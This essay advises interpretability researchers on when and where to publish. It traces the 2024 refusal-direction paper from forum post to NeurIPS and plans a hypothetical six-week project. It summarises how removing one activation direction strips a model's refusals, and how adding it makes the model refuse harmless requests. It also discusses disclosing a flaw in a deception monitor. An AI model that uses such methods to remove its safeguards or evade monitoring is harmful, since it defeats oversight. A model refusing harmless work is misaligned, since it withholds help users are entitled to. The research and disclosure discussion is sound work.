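NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR let authors post a preprint under their names while the same paper is under anonymous review. Usually the submitted file must not identify its authors, and the preprint must not name the conference reviewing it. Authors should cite their own forum post as if someone else had written it, and remove their names from any code they link to. Organisers revise these rules every year, so authors should read the current call for papers before posting anything. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics used to bar authors from posting a named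 preprint from a month before the deadline until the decision.

Even when a conference allows authors to post during review, a post can reveal who wrote the paper. Interpretability is a small field, and a referee may well have read a popular post on the same result. Losing anonymity matters most to unaffiliated authors, since referees may give the benefit of the doubt to a paper they know comes from a famous lab. An unknown author could stay anonymous by posting nothing until the decision, but then the result would have almost no readers for months. Posting earlier is usually better, because few referees are likely to see an unknown author's post.

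A workshop may invite papers that are still under review for the main conference, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS did in 2025. Its deadline was August 22, about a month before NeurIPS announced its decisions, so authors whose papers the main track rejected could still present them at the same conference.

### The refusal paper

A well-known result from 2024 appeared in almost every kind of venue in under eight months. On April 27, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They found that a chat model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations. Removing this direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

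| Date in 2024 | Stage | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| April 27 | Forum post by five authors | The main experiments and a notebook for trying the method |
| April 28 | Edit to the post | A section on related work |
| June 17 | arXiv paper by seven authors | 13 models instead of 10, a comparison with other methods on a standard benchmark, and tests of the models' other abilities |
| July | ICML workshop | A specialist audience |
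| July 15 and October 30 | Revised arXiv versions | Corrections and changes to the text |
| December | NeurIPS main track | Formal publication |

The project came out of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, and Neel Nanda was the mentor. The post was presented as a preview of a coming paper. Nina Rimsky and Daniel Paleka, who were thanked in the post for reviewing it, co-authored the paper that appeared seven weeks later, Rimsky under the name Panickssery.

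The post drew 87 comments, far more than most technical posts get. The comment with the clearest effect came from Dan Hendrycks, who passed on a complaint from Andy Zou. Both had worked on an earlier paper about reading and altering concepts in a model's activations, and Zou wrote that one section of it already showed the same result. The post had no related work section. Andy Arditi apologised for this and said the team had always planned to cite the earlier paper in its own paper, but he maintained that the section Zou mentioned described strengthening refusal, not removing it. Zou replied that an online demonstration of the earlier method did remove refusal.

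The authors quickly added a related-work section describing the overlap. They also deleted their suggested citation so that nobody would mistake the post for a finished academic paper. Hendrycks wrote that fair coverage in the paper would settle the matter. Arthur Conmy, who knew the authors but hadn't worked on the project, thought each side had wrongly assumed the other was acting in bad faith, but that the criticism had improved the post.

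Another reader doubted that the method was useful, because nobody had compared it with good alternatives, such as retraining a model to comply. Nanda asked whether a strong result on HarmBench, a standard test of jailbreaks, would be convincing. The reader said it would if the method beat the best existing ones under the same assumptions. The arXiv paper included a benchmark comparison.

A third reader pointed out that a few sample answers couldn't prove that the altered models still worked properly, and ran a quick perplexity test on an altered version of Llama 3. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. The altered model scored 9.22 and the ordinary one 9.75, so the alteration seemed to have done no harm. But the tester had stored the ordinary model's weights at lower precision, and another commenter explained that Llama 3 is unusually sensitive to this. The comparison was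 unfair, though it showed the authors what evidence sceptics would want. Their paper reports that removing the direction has little effect on a model's other abilities.

We can't credit the comments with all of this. Arditi told the third reader that the team was already planning such tests, and the team had promised more rigorous evaluations in the post. They had also started the paper's analysis of jailbreaks before anybody asked about it. The comments certainly changed how the authors described earlier work, and probably influenced which comparisons they put in the paper.

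The first arXiv version of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* was marked as a preprint under review, with no venue given. The paper later appeared in the proceedings of the ICML workshop and the NeurIPS main track. Because the preprint was already online, the authors' names were public for most of the anonymous review. The paper's central claim, that a single direction mediates refusal in 13 models, did not change during review between the first arXiv version and the NeurIPS proceedings.

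The 87 comments and the NeurIPS review did not settle the question, and later research has complicated the claim. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) divided refusals into 11 kinds, such as refusing a dangerous request and declining a task the model can't do, and found a different direction for each. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, which helps explain why the single-direction account worked so well.

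### Releasing a post and a paper together

The refusal team used its post to get comments before writing the paper. Authors who have already finished their paper can use a post to advertise and explain it. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma (and why it matters)*, posted by Engels, McDougall and colleagues on June 20, 2026, summarises a study of one of Google's models for forum readers and links to the full arXiv paper at the top. The paper has 14 authors, but the post lists only eight of them, so anyone who wants to credit the research should cite the paper.

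Releasing a forum post and an arXiv paper together lets forum readers check the full methods and gives other researchers a paper to cite from the first day. But readers' objections then arrive after the authors have written everything up. They can still revise the paper, although they may be less willing to rethink a finished paper than a preview.

Some authors add the link later. The forum post for a project supervised by Lewis Smith and Nanda, which used sparse autoencoders to analyse collections of text, now directs readers to an updated paper. Adding the link takes a minute and prevents people from relying on old results.

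### Nanda's advice

Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers, mostly on mechanistic interpretability. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he advises mentees to spend most of a project doing the best science they can and to work out how to present it for a conference near the end. He suggests they start writing about a month before the deadline. If adapting the paper for the conference made it noticeably worse, they can reverse those changes before uploading it to arXiv.

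If a referee is likely to find a replication dull, the authors could open the conference version with their one new experiment, then put the replication first again in the arXiv version. Editing the paper before uploading it can undo a change in presentation, but it can't fix the choice to run a showier but weaker experiment.

Nanda calls peer review "notoriously terrible for seeking truth" and says that referees favour papers that seem new and exciting but don't challenge their beliefs. In support, Nanda cites the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees. That experiment is good evidence that decisions are inconsistent, but it didn't test whether referees have these biases or whether their comments make papers more accurate.

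People at the start of their careers are an exception. Nanda accepts that a first-author paper at a leading conference can really help a researcher's career, especially if it is one of their first one or two. Nanda doesn't have a PhD, is already well known, and admits to being in a fortunate position. A newcomer who ignored conferences for the same reasons would be taking a much bigger risk.

A paper also leaves out a lot of what its authors learned, which might include the settings that made a method work, a mistake that delayed the team by months, or a hunch they believe but can't defend. Nanda recommends putting this material in the first appendix or in an accompanying blog post. Someone trying to reproduce the result may need these details more than anything in the main text.

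Nanda's guide also advises authors to verify at least three-quarters of the experiments they mention, ideally by rewriting the code or reaching the same result another way. Checking matters more when the same claim will appear in three or four places. Nanda illustrates the risk of overconfidence with *A Toy Model of Universality*, the first of the conflicting accounts of how networks combine group elements. Nanda worked out the supposed algorithm before the team had its main evidence. The evidence seemed to confirm it, but later researchers found that the networks were doing something else.

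David Krueger, the academic who wanted funders to insist on legible work, gives academic publication more weight than Nanda does. Nanda mainly considers how an accepted paper helps its author, while Krueger worries that experts would otherwise miss the work. A good arXiv paper mostly addresses Krueger's concern, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone who knows the older research will read it closely.

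I would side with Nanda on the order of the work and with Krueger on its destination.

### A six-week finding

Suppose an unaffiliated researcher spends six weeks, about 240 hours, studying an open model with a billion parameters. They find an attention head that responds when a user contradicts an earlier statement, and patching the head changes whether the model mentions the contradiction. The experiments end on December 4, 2026, seven weeks before ICML's deadline. The hours below are rough guesses.

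| Dates | Step | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| December 7–11 | Rewrite the main experiment from scratch and add a random baseline | 20 |
| December 14–16 | Write the forum post and release the code | 15 |
| December 17–January 3 | Answer comments, run a control that a reader suggests, find an arXiv endorser | 15 |
| January 4–15 | Turn the post into a paper | 50 |
| January 18–22 | Package the paper for ICML, remove names and submit | 15 |
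| January 25 | Undo any harmful changes and upload to arXiv | 5 |
| Spring | Reply to ICML's referees | 20 |
| Around May | Send a short version to a workshop, if a suitable one runs | 5 |

The plan takes 145 hours on top of the research. The author spends the first 35 hours getting the result to alignment readers by December 16, another 70 producing an arXiv paper, and 35 more on ICML. If a commenter finds a fatal flaw over the holidays, the author will have spent 50 hours and can skip the other 95.

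The author should claim only that this head exists in this model, since they haven't tested other models. They should write the post in their own words to follow LessWrong's rules on AI text. A public post with working code gives a potential arXiv endorser something to judge.

Converting a post into a paper can still be worth fifty hours, even though language models can now do the formatting. The time is better spent on figures, earlier work and a full account of the method. Conmy suspects that arXiv rejected some alignment papers because moderators could tell that their authors had rushed the conversion. A rejection in January would also use up half of the author's monthly allowance.

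ICML accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2026, so the author needs a plan for rejection. They could revise the paper in response to the referees and send it to TMLR in June. At the journal's median speed, they would get a decision in September. ICML may also expect the author to review other papers, which could easily add 20 hours of work.

Someone who wants a research job should probably do all this, because it would be their first paper and Nanda's exception applies, but someone who only wants others to use the finding could stop at arXiv.

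### When the circumstances change

If the head turned out to do nothing, the author would have a negative result, and the plan should be shorter. Nanda values such results but warns that a method can also fail because the researcher was unlucky or made a mistake. The author should spend perhaps 20 extra hours reproducing a case where the method is known to work. Without that control, readers can't tell whether the method or the experiment was at fault. A forum post and a four-page workshop paper would then be enough for most negative results. Smith and colleagues published theirs on sparse autoencoders in a forum post. If the author tests the method on several models and finds a general pattern, TMLR is a better choice than ICML, because its referees can't reject a paper for being unexciting.

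A doctoral student with the original, positive finding should put the ICML paper first. The student needs formal publications more than the unaffiliated author does, and arXiv is much less of an obstacle because a supervisor can endorse the student or upload the paper as a co-author. The student could wait until January 25 to write the forum post, which would take about five hours with the paper finished. The student would then miss the public comments in December, so should send the draft to two or three people outside the supervisor's group before the deadline. NeurIPS usually closes to submissions at about the time ICML announces its decisions, so a student with poor reviews in March should start revising before the rejection arrives.

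A lab employee's first step is to ask what the company allows and how long approval takes, because no public calendar lists approval times. The lab's name will attract readers to a post or web article, so a conference paper is less urgent. An arXiv copy is still worth five hours of work, since some academic indexes don't cover company websites. If the finding concerns a model that outsiders can't inspect, the most useful extra work is to repeat the main experiment on an open model.

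The schedule changes most if safety teams need the result this month. For example, the head might feed a monitor that several companies use to spot deception, and that monitor might fail on a newly released model. The author should ask one other person to run the code, which might take a day, then write directly to the affected teams and publish a short post within the week. The post should say which checks are still missing. An arXiv paper can follow in a few weeks, and the author can decide about a conference later.

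Before publishing, this author also has to consider whether the post would help someone evade the monitor. Arditi and colleagues faced a similar question about their refusal work, because their method removes a model's safeguards. They decided that publishing added no new risk, because people could already strip those safeguards cheaply by retraining and versions of the same models without safety training were publicly available. Publishing a newly discovered flaw in a monitor that companies rely on would add risk, so the author should tell those companies privately and give them a short, fixed time to repair it before publishing the details.
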